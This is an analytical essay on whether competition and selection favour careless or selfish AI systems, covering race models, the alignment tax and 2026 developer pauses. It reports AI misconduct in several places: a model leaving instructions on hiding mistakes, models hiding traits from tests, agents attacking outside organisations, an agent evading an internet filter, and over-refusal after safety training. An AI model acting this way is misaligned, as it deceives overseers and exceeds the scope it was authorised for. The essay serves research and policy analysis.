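Reciprocity works when those who help can expect help in return, either from the same individual or from others who hear about it. People have plenty to offer AI systems now, including electricity and chips. Hendrycks expects this to change once AIs can do everything better without us. He compares us to ravens, which people rarely cooperate with because there is little to gain from it.

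Animals also help their relatives, who share their genes. By a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out, selection favours helping when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is how closely related the two individuals are, *b* is the benefit to the one who receives help, and *c* is the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between an AI and a human *r* is close to zero, and hardly any benefit would be large enough. AIs would have much more in common with one another, so this mechanism might lead them to favour their own kind.

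Cooperative groups can also outcompete uncooperative ones. For this to favour AIs that cooperate with people, groups of people and AIs would have to outcompete groups of AIs alone, and Hendrycks doubts that people would contribute enough. Competition between groups can also make their members more hostile to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.

More intelligent systems might be more moral. This would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AIs choose to act on them. Hendrycks accepts that all three might be true but wouldn't bet humanity's future on it. A utilitarian AI, for example, might conclude that it could create more pleasure by replacing people with machines.

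These arguments are fairly convincing about what would evolve if nobody intervened. But if a developer can train concern for people into a system and keep copying the systems that have it, that concern can spread without kinship or reciprocity. Hendrycks discusses an artificial conscience that blocks immoral actions, and designs that would prevent an AI from working properly unless people were doing well. He points out that very unequal partnerships exist in nature. For example, corals shelter algae and receive as much as 90% of the organic material the algae make. He worries that selection would keep acting against any such arrangement that made an AI less competitive. Much therefore depends on how strong that selection is and how long it lasts.

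### How quickly could careless systems take over?

Suppose that careless systems start at 10% of the population and multiply 1.5 times as fast as careful ones each year. At first there is one careless system for every nine careful ones. After *t* years the ratio of careless to careful systems is

(1/9) × 1.5^*t*

The two kinds are equally common when 1.5^*t* equals 9, which takes about 5.4 years (ln 9 / ln 1.5). After another 5.4 years, careless systems make up 90% of the population. This can happen while the number of careful systems is still growing, for example if they double every year and the careless ones triple.

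If careless systems begin at 1%, they still reach half in 11.3 years. The size of their advantage matters much more than their starting share. If they multiply only 5% faster, they need 45 years to grow from 10% to half. They also need the advantage to last. If it disappears after two years, perhaps because careful developers have found a cheaper method, careless systems will have grown from 10% to 20% and will stay there.

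A penalty can have the same effect. Suppose regulators, insurers or customers get a fraction *q* of careless systems withdrawn each year. The careless systems' relative growth is then 1.5 × (1 − *q*). When *q* is one third, this equals 1, so they have no advantage and their share stays at 10%. If half are withdrawn each year, their share falls to 2.6% after five years. But someone would have to identify the careless systems first, and overseers are finding it harder to tell how well a model is aligned.

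Careless systems can also grow in number while their share of the population falls. If careful systems double every year, careless ones that lose half their starting number to the penalty still multiply by 1.5. The penalty would stop them from taking over the population, but their growing number would still be dangerous if a single careless system could cause a catastrophe.

### Selection and deliberate change

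The calculation assumes that careless systems always have careless successors. In practice developers can change what a system passes on. An equation that George Price published in 1970, which Hendrycks calls the central equation for the evolution of traits, separates this effect from selection:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of successors a system leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is how much a system's successors differ from it in that trait. E is the average over all systems. The first term, the covariance Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors, so it measures selection. The second term measures changes made in copying.

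In the example, let *z* be 1 for a careless system and 0 for a careful one, so that the average of *z* is the careless share. A careful system leaves 1 successor and a careless one leaves 1.5, so the average number of successors is 1.05. The covariance between *z* and the number of successors is 0.045, and dividing it by 1.05 gives 0.043. If every copy is exact, the careless share rises from 10% to 14.3% in the first year. If people instead correct 30% of the careless systems' successors before releasing them, the second term is −0.043 and the share stays at 10%.

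If people correct a fraction *c* of careless systems every year, the careless share settles at 1 − 3*c*, where the two terms cancel. Correcting 10% leaves 70% of the population careless, while correcting a third or more eventually eliminates careless systems. So selection doesn't have to end with a single type. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated users who chose and instructed AI assistants by imitating whoever was doing best. Because new variants kept appearing, the population never settled on one type but fluctuated around an equilibrium.

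In biology the second term is usually small, since mutations are mostly random and a blacksmith's children don't inherit his muscles. In AI it could be large. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes between selection among existing models, improvements that one model learns and later models inherit, and changes made by agents that direct the search for better versions themselves. Large deliberate changes could overwhelm selection, for better or worse. Narrow training on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned without any competition, and GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions for later versions of itself on how to conceal mistakes.

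The equation holds for any population, so we can't use it to predict which term will be larger in AI development. It does show that Hendrycks's conclusion doesn't follow from selection alone. But the developers who built a careless system are in the best position to correct it, and they have shown little interest in that, so someone else may have to make them do it.

### Dogs, cats and AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are very easy to meet. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad meaning of natural selection to show that AI undergoes it, then draws conclusions that hold only for a narrower meaning, blind selection, in which nobody is choosing.

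Their reply builds on the work of Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology who treats processes as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit their traits from one or two parents, differ from them in small, undirected ways, and succeed because of their own characteristics. AI development fits this pattern less well. Companies borrow ideas from their rivals, so a system can inherit traits from many predecessors, and engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which systems to develop and release.

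Boudry and Friederich compare AI with domesticated animals. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people have controlled their reproduction, often killing dogs that attacked humans or stopping them from breeding. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, as most choose their own mates. AI systems are still very much domesticated. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

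Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill. The result depends on what the breeders want, and market competition might keep them from selecting the traits they would like. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has sometimes made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear reactors have become safer over the decades, although early critics expected competition to erode safety standards.

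These examples show that competition need not favour careless firms, but they rely on conditions that AI may not meet. A plane crash is impossible to overlook, it kills the airline's customers, and investigators can usually find the cause. An AI system's faults may stay hidden for years and mostly hurt people who never bought it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a wider range of uses than a reactor and is harder to understand, but they reply that plant breeders worked for centuries without knowing what a gene was. However, some of the potatoes those breeders produced turned out to be poisonous. The breeders could stop planting them, but an AI system may be harder to withdraw.

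A capable AI might also realise what its breeders are selecting for and hide its other traits. Hendrycks compares this with human societies, which have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because some people are aggressive only when they can get away with it. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would need selfish motives before it could hide them, so the argument may be circular.

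The argument isn't circular if selfish variants can arise by accident. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models have a hidden goal and tests expose 8 of them. Rejecting those 8 reduces the share with a hidden goal from 10% to about 2%. But the tests missed the other two, and if developers build the next generation from them, the same tests may catch fewer. Boudry and Friederich are right that a Darwinian build-up of selfishness would have to continue through many generations without developers noticing and responding. They know of no good reason to expect that, but the growing difficulty of monitoring models may be one.

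Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems went feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, selection could well make them selfish and dangerous. A system that broke out of a test environment would also have to reproduce and obtain its own resources to become feral. They add that very intelligent AIs might direct their own evolution, in which case that evolution still wouldn't be blind. But if many AIs each planned their own successors, they would still compete, and the outcome might be one that none of them had planned.

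Biologists and philosophers disagree about how close AI is to that point. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They want AI reproduction to remain under complete and centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry called their view of how near the danger is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle, by which a lack of full certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but say regulators can't apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. That seems right, since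 a company could keep formal control over every release while leaving nearly all the decisions to its models.

### What do buyers select for?

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had offered verbal arguments instead of a model. Evolutionary biology and economics have many models, and Cowen suggested two things that any model of AI evolution should include.

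One reason natural selection may not favour selfish AI is that people do the selecting, at least in the early days. They reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AIs will evolve to please people. Some buyers may want a ruthless agent, but Cowen doesn't look for ruthlessness when he hires research assistants, and he doubts that everyone else does.

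His other suggestion is that people can give AIs contracts, as they do with human agents whose work they can't fully observe. An owner could charge an agent a fixed fee and let it keep all the profit. An agent that didn't mind risk would then have the same reason as the owner to make good decisions. If AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would be a form of selection. Contracts work only if the AI wants what they offer and can't get more by breaking them, and an AI with nothing to lose would be hard to fine.

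Hendrycks's best answer to the point about buyers is that they select for usefulness only as far as they can see it. An AI can spread by being useful or by merely appearing so, for instance by telling people what they want to hear. One example is the experiment in which models trained on human approval became better at convincing people but no better at their tasks. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which supports Hendrycks here.

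Suppose that an AI's rating is the sum of its real usefulness and its charm, and that the two vary independently, following bell curves of the same width. An AI rated ten points above the mean will then, on average, owe five of those points to usefulness and five to charm. If competition makes the leading products about equally useful, most of the remaining difference in their ratings will come from charm, so buyers will mostly be selecting for charm even though they choose freely.

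A buyer may also choose a system she knows is risky, because her competitors have done so or because the risk falls on somebody else. Hendrycks therefore sees little point in separating natural from artificial selection, since people mostly select what keeps them competitive. This goes too far, because it matters a great deal whether people can change the criteria for selection. Governments have changed them by regulating aviation safety, but people can't change them for lions. Still, Cowen's point doesn't show that the current criteria are good. A model with fixed growth rates also can't show when developers themselves have a reason to cut corners, because it leaves out their strategy.

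Researchers have since begun to build the models Cowen asked for. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adapts the mathematics of biological evolution to AIs that design their successors, and assumes that people will at first decide which lineages receive computing power. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans and AIs as two populations that affect each other. In this model, aligned behaviour reduces an AI's immediate reproduction but can strengthen people's ability to support AI systems. Selection can then favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour, because long-term success depends on compound growth in a risky environment.

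A lineage that mixes self-directed and aligned systems can outgrow a lineage of either kind alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that self-directed systems triple in good years and shrink to a fifth in bad ones, while aligned systems stay level in good years and grow by 20% in bad ones. If good and bad years alternate, a purely self-directed lineage shrinks by about 23% a year on average, and a purely aligned one grows by about 10%. A lineage that splits itself equally between the two every year doubles in good years and keeps 70% of its size in bad ones, so it grows by about 18% a year on average. No AI in this model has to care about people or decide to cooperate. However, in the paper's model, selection favours no alignment at all if aligned behaviour doesn't reach its target accurately enough.

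*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents answered arithmetic problems for money. The researchers replaced each agent that went bankrupt with a new one, whose instructions were a mutated version of those given to one of the five most profitable agents. The population developed undesirable traits that the market didn't directly reward, because those traits were linked to others that it did reward. The market was small and artificial, and the researchers designed it partly to demonstrate such links. The result still counts against the hope that AIs will evolve to be what buyers want, because buyers can also get traits they didn't select for.

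### A drift that nobody could stop?

Remmelt Ellen and his mentor Forrest Landry make the much stronger claim that any population of machines that maintains itself will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, even if it starts out aligned. Ellen's concern in *The convergent dynamic we missed* is selection among the machines' components, which would happen whatever goals the system had. He distinguishes this from the familiar idea that an AI will seek resources because they help with its goals.

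A self-maintaining system has to replace its parts as they wear out, so it must run mines, chemical plants and factories. New hardware and code will differ slightly from the old, and so will their effects on the surroundings. Components whose side-effects help to maintain or reproduce components like them will become more common. Ellen calls the result substrate-needs convergence, because the system drifts towards the conditions its physical material needs. Chips don't need oxygen or food, and making and running them can involve temperatures and pressures that would kill a person. Landry estimates that the drift would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years.

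The obvious objection is that a capable aligned system would notice the drift and prevent it. It could keep exact copies of its own code, leaving no variation for selection to act on, and remove components that spread for their own benefit, much as an immune system destroys tumours. It could also protect its data from errors by storing three copies of each piece and using the version that most copies share. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an error, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a trillion. More copies would make errors rarer still and need only modest extra storage.

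Ellen replies that error correction at one level doesn't guarantee correct behaviour at the next. A perfectly copied program can still have harmful effects under new conditions, and a system that learns will keep changing by design. Monitoring all the effects of one component requires many other components, whose effects need monitoring too. He concludes that no system could detect and correct every side-effect of its own operation.

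That conclusion is plausible, but the stronger claim doesn't follow from it. Control of an unstable aircraft is also incomplete, yet it works as long as corrections remove deviations faster than they build up. Ellen and Landry would have to show that the uncorrected side-effects keep pushing in the same direction and accumulate faster than a very capable system could reverse them. A rise in temperature large enough to threaten human life would be easy to measure, whichever of a billion components had caused it. Machines that tolerate deadly conditions also don't necessarily need them everywhere, just as chip factories already use poisonous gases but keep them inside the building.

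The objection also makes the large assumption that the system is aligned and powerful enough to restrain every competitor, including other AIs. Hendrycks expects many AIs to develop side by side, in which case no single system could suppress selection. If the AIs were indifferent to people, something like Ellen and Landry's drift could happen simply because keeping the planet habitable costs money, without any subtle accumulation of side-effects.

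## When does a race punish the careful developer?

Careless systems can spread without anyone planning it, but developers also make plans based on what their competitors might do. Suppose two companies each want to spend six more months testing their next model. If both do, neither falls behind, but a company that does so alone lets the other reach the market first. Each may then skip the tests regardless of what it expects the other to do, so both take a risk that neither wanted.

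Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the usual case for racing in these terms but argues that racing isn't in a competitor's own interest. Simple models show when each view would be right.

### Two developers and one prize

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two developers each choose a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that their system turns out to be safe if they win. The first developer wins with probability

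1/2 + *k*(*s*₂ − *s*₁)/2

where *k* measures how much cutting safety helps. (If the formula gives less than 0 or more than 1, the probability is 0 or 1.) A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both developers, whoever causes it. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, a developer doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

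Let *k* be 4 and *e* be 1, and suppose both developers start with full safety. Each can expect 0.5. If the first cuts its safety to 75%, it is certain to win and can expect 0.75. If the second then makes the same cut, each can expect 0.375, which is less than they started with. Each can still gain by cutting further until both reach 25%. At that point each can expect 0.125, and the chance of disaster is 75%.

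To see why they stop there, suppose both have the same safety *s* and one considers a small cut of *x*. The cut raises its chance of winning by *kx*/2, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs *x*/2. The gain and the cost are equal when *kse* = 1, so both developers choose

*s* = min(1, 1/(*ke*))

Cutting safety benefits a developer only if *ke* is greater than 1. With *k* = 4, safety is 25% when *e* is 1, 50% when *e* is 0.5, and 100% when *e* is 0.25. When *k* is 1, a developer who took no precautions would be certain to beat a fully careful rival, but neither would cut safety at all, because winning without precautions would always end in disaster and so be worth nothing.

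If *ke* is greater than 1, a developer who refuses to cut safety does worse than one who cuts it. With *k* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, both developers choose 50% safety. A developer who insisted on 75% would never win, and its expected payoff would fall from 0.375 to 0.25. Its restraint wouldn't make anyone safer either, because the rival would build the system with the same 50% chance of disaster.

The model assumes, generously, that developers know how safe their own systems are. It also leaves out everyone except the developers. Two developers may both prefer full safety to the outcome of their race and still want less safety than the public would choose for them.

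### More teams, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses its level of safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The payoffs are the same as in the illustration. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting safety. If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, every team chooses a safety of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. The illustration matches this case with two teams and *μ* = 2/*k*.

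Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everybody's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
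| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but can reduce it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

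In this model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because each team must then choose one level of safety for every situation. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to 1, so it takes full precautions when it is far ahead and hardly any when a rival is close. AI developers now publish test scores with nearly every release, and the leading models' scores are close together, which is the dangerous case in the model.

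However, the teams choose their level of safety only once and can't react to what the others do. Real developers can change course many times, and in models that allow this, information can make the race safer.

### When developers can respond to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms can only end up racing. If it is high, racing for ever is no longer stable, but staying level with safety research is, even without a regulator. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other.

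The firms' idea of high risk may be very different from the public's. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they advanced together at full speed, and that safety research advances half as fast. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, racing forever is worth more to the firms than keeping pace with safety research unless the effective risk of disaster exceeds 5% a year. Even two firms that trusted each other completely might therefore choose to race. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

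Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Developers keep their newest models private for a time, so outside inspection could make the race safer in this respect.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, look at populations of developers who copy whichever strategies do well. Careless developers work *v* times as fast as careful ones, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. When the prize is close and much larger than any profits along the way, developers as a group do better by being careful if

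*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

but careful behaviour spreads without help only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

The 3 is the ratio of what careless and careful developers win, before allowing for speed and setbacks, when each faces one opponent of each kind. Two developers of the same kind split the prize equally, but a careless developer wins all of it against a careful one. The careless developer therefore collects one and a half prizes in total, and the careful one collects half a prize.

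If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Developers choose less safety than is good for them as a group only between these limits. Above 78% they are careful anyway, so regulation has no effect. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that regulation may do harm by holding back useful innovation. The result can also reverse in a long race for a very distant prize, where careful developers, and those who start carefully and then copy their opponent, do better than careless ones if setbacks or detection are likely enough.

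This model counts only the developers' own welfare, so it does not show that a 30% risk of an AI catastrophe is acceptable. Even in the version where a disaster affects several parties, all of them are in the race. If outsiders could die, the lower limit would be much lower, and regulation would help in many more cases. The upper limit would not change, because it depends on what developers gain and lose.

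Whom regulators punish also matters. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares penalties for all risk-taking with penalties only for developers who break a promise to be safe. In short races, penalising everyone who takes risks can deter developers from taking worthwhile ones. Penalising only broken promises avoids this, because developers are free not to promise. The comparison again assumes that regulators might forbid too much, which is less of a worry if the risk is extinction.

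### Leaders, laggards and agreements

A developer's place in the race can matter as much as its preferences. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states competing over a dangerous technology. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the trailing state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close, it cuts corners to have a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's public-information case, by contrast, a tie is always the most dangerous position.

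A little experimental evidence supports the worry about developers who fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. People playing a game have far less at stake than a company or a state, so the experiment shows that the motive exists but doesn't measure how strong it would be in practice.

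Making a technology safer can also encourage developers to take more risks with it, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that this can cancel or reverse the benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a milder effect. In its model, when every laboratory has to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the laboratories raise the share they use to make AI more capable from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but by less than it would if the laboratories had not sped up.

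Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and then worked out how strong the competition must be to make laboratories race that fast, so these figures are not forecasts. The model does explain why the laboratories go too fast. Each counts only part of the danger it creates and hopes to take the prize from the others, though there is only one prize to win.

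More competitors generally make this worse. In Gan's model, two laboratories would take almost 28 months and four would take less than 15. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. It also finds that in a large enough market, firms race even though they would expect success to leave them worse off. The paper mentions mergers and ways to bind firms to their promises as policies that can help in some circumstances.

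Developers might also agree to be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that this is easier if developers trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating, and lose a lot if everybody is careless. It also helps if, when one developer breaks the agreement, that developer gains little and those who kept it lose little. These last two conditions correspond to a small *k* in the illustration. Askell and colleagues also point out that being first may not be worth much, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

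A leader could also share discoveries with a laggard that agrees to give up one kind of technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes such a pact. It can hold without an enforcer if each side is better off keeping it than breaking it. This approach suits a dangerous technology that can be separated from useful ones. Separating them may be difficult with general-purpose AI, where the same discovery might improve both a medical adviser and a hacking agent.

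### What safety training costs in ability

All these models depend on how much a developer gains by being careless. If the alignment tax were zero, a developer would gain nothing by cutting safety, so *k* would be 0 and even bitter enemies would choose full safety. They would also choose it if the tax were small enough to keep *ke* at or below 1.

The most direct measurements come from models that write out their reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took one such model and trained it on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. They used two sets of examples, one with long written reasoning and one with a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. They then tested it on mathematics and difficult science questions:

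| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on refusals with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model much safer by this measure but worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The longer ones lowered its reasoning score by 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers almost a third of the time.

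The tax varied a lot between models. After training on the longer refusals, a second model lost only 1 point on the science questions, or two questions out of 198. However, its rate of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. A third model lost 8 points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the second model lost less because the examples came from a related model and resembled its own reasoning. If so, much of the tax may come from making a model imitate an unfamiliar style, which developers could avoid.

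Researchers have tried several ways of reducing the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that, during safety training, freezes the parts of a model most important to its reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that blending models worked well in an earlier study but that the known remedies still left a slight loss.

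A more recent attempt comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*. They train a model on safety and reasoning together, and work out at each step which changes to its numbers would improve each one. If the change for safety would damage reasoning, they remove the part that does the damage:

corrected change = *g* − (*g*·*r* / *r*·*r*) × *r*

Here *g* is the change that would improve safety and *r* is the change that would improve reasoning, each written as a list of numbers. To get *g*·*r*, we multiply matching entries and add up the results. The correction applies only when *g*·*r* is negative. If *r* is (1, 0) and *g* is (−0.6, 0.8), then *g*·*r* is −0.6, and the corrected change is (0, 0.8). This keeps most of the push towards safety and removes the part that would have made the model reason worse. The correction is exact only for very small steps, so some damage can still build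 up over a long training run.

On tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the average score rose from 45.9% to 47.4% in the smallest model, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% in the next, and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% in a third. These differences are small enough to be noise. Average safety scores rose much more, for example from 44% to 93% in the second model. The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, lost about 1 point on a test of general knowledge.

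Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their own figures show an increase in unnecessary refusals. When they tested a model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the original refused fewer than 5%, while a safety-trained version, whose safety scores match those of the second model above, refused 48%. Extra training on harmless examples reduced this to 22%. A customer whose legitimate question is refused benefits little from the model's ability to reason about it correctly.

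The comparison with the original model may also understate the tax, because the safety-trained models had extra practice at reasoning. A careless rival could have given its own model the same practice without the safety training. In a race, the careful developer's model should therefore be compared with the best one a rival could have built using the same resources.

All these studies measure how much developers give up to make a model refuse certain requests, which is only a small and easily checked part of alignment. Nobody has measured how much developers would give up to make a model try to do what its overseers want when the overseers can't check its work, because nobody knows how to do that reliably. They might give up a lot if they have to abandon the designs that are hardest to monitor, or little if somebody finds a better training method.

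### When alignment improves the product

Customers usually want a system that does what they ask. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger and had no such training. Training on feedback made models worse at some standard tests, including translation, but mixing in some of the original training reduced the decline. In the same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training lowered small models' scores on many tests but raised larger models' scores on some.

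Customers give a developer reason to do this kind of alignment work even without a regulator. Someone who pays an AI to look up earnings figures doesn't want it to invent them, as one of OpenAI's models did, and a company that uses a coding agent doesn't want it to attack strangers. For such faults, the alignment tax can be negative, and a careless developer would fall behind because its product was worse.

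A careful developer's benefit from safety depends on buyers being able to notice it, as it does with airlines. Drug companies compete intensely, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that they rarely race to the bottom on safety, because they need approval before selling a drug, they can be liable for harm, and doctors and patients prefer drugs with proven safety. AI buyers can see that an answer was unhelpful, but not that the model would behave differently if it no longer expected to be tested. Customers may therefore be least willing to pay for the alignment work that matters most for a superintelligence.

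### Losing points and losing months

The alignment tax on a developer can be lost capability or lost time. In Huang and colleagues' study, refusal training lowered accuracy by up to 31 points but took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors. Testing a finished model for three months doesn't reduce its ability, but a competitor may release something better in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious ones.

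As progress speeds up, a loss of capability sets a careful developer back less, but a delay sets it back more. A loss of 1 point on some test puts the developer two weeks behind if rivals improve by 2 points a month, but only one week behind if they improve by 4. Anthropic's models now seem to be improving at 1.9 times their old pace, and at that rate waiting three months gives up as much progress as waiting almost six months used to. With better training methods, alignment could therefore take away almost no capability while testing sets a developer further back every year.

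Slowing down delays a laboratory less than one might expect, as long as computing power keeps growing. In Gan's model, a laboratory that halves the share of its computing power devoted to capability research finishes in 22 months instead of 18. If its two rivals keep to the original schedule, its chance of winning falls from 33% to about 27%. The size of that drop depends on how strong Gan assumed the competition to be, but it suggests that a moderately careful developer might be only somewhat less likely to win.

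A careful developer's chances also depend on whether its delays accumulate. A developer that continues its research while it tests each model may stay three months behind, which in Gan's model gives it a 29% chance of the prize. One that stops its research for three months with every generation will be a year behind after four, and its chance will have fallen to 17%.

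## What happened when leading developers slowed down?

If competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage, a developer that slows down should fall behind, and its rivals should press ahead rather than slow down too. Several leading developers slowed down in 2026, some after accidents and others, by their own account, as a precaution. The year is a rough test of both predictions, because nobody knows how far each company would have got without its delays, and most public information about the delays comes from the companies themselves.

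### A pledge withdrawn and a model held back

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models improve, took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the company's promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, when everyone's capability is known, the leader similarly takes full precautions only if it is far ahead.

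Yet Anthropic was holding a model back in the same months. According to Tech Trenches, a personal blog that is very critical of the company, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Even if he is right, Anthropic still had one of the strongest models in the world when the delay ended. Outsiders could see that Mythos wasn't for sale, but only Anthropic knew when it would otherwise have been ready.

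### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In August, after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, so the pause probably delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than months. Anthropic had also found that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

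These pauses in 2026 were less coordinated than some researchers had hoped, because each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop certain work and notify the others, who would stop related work too. They would all resume only when they reached agreed safety thresholds.

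On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI has since said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but not how large. Later in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

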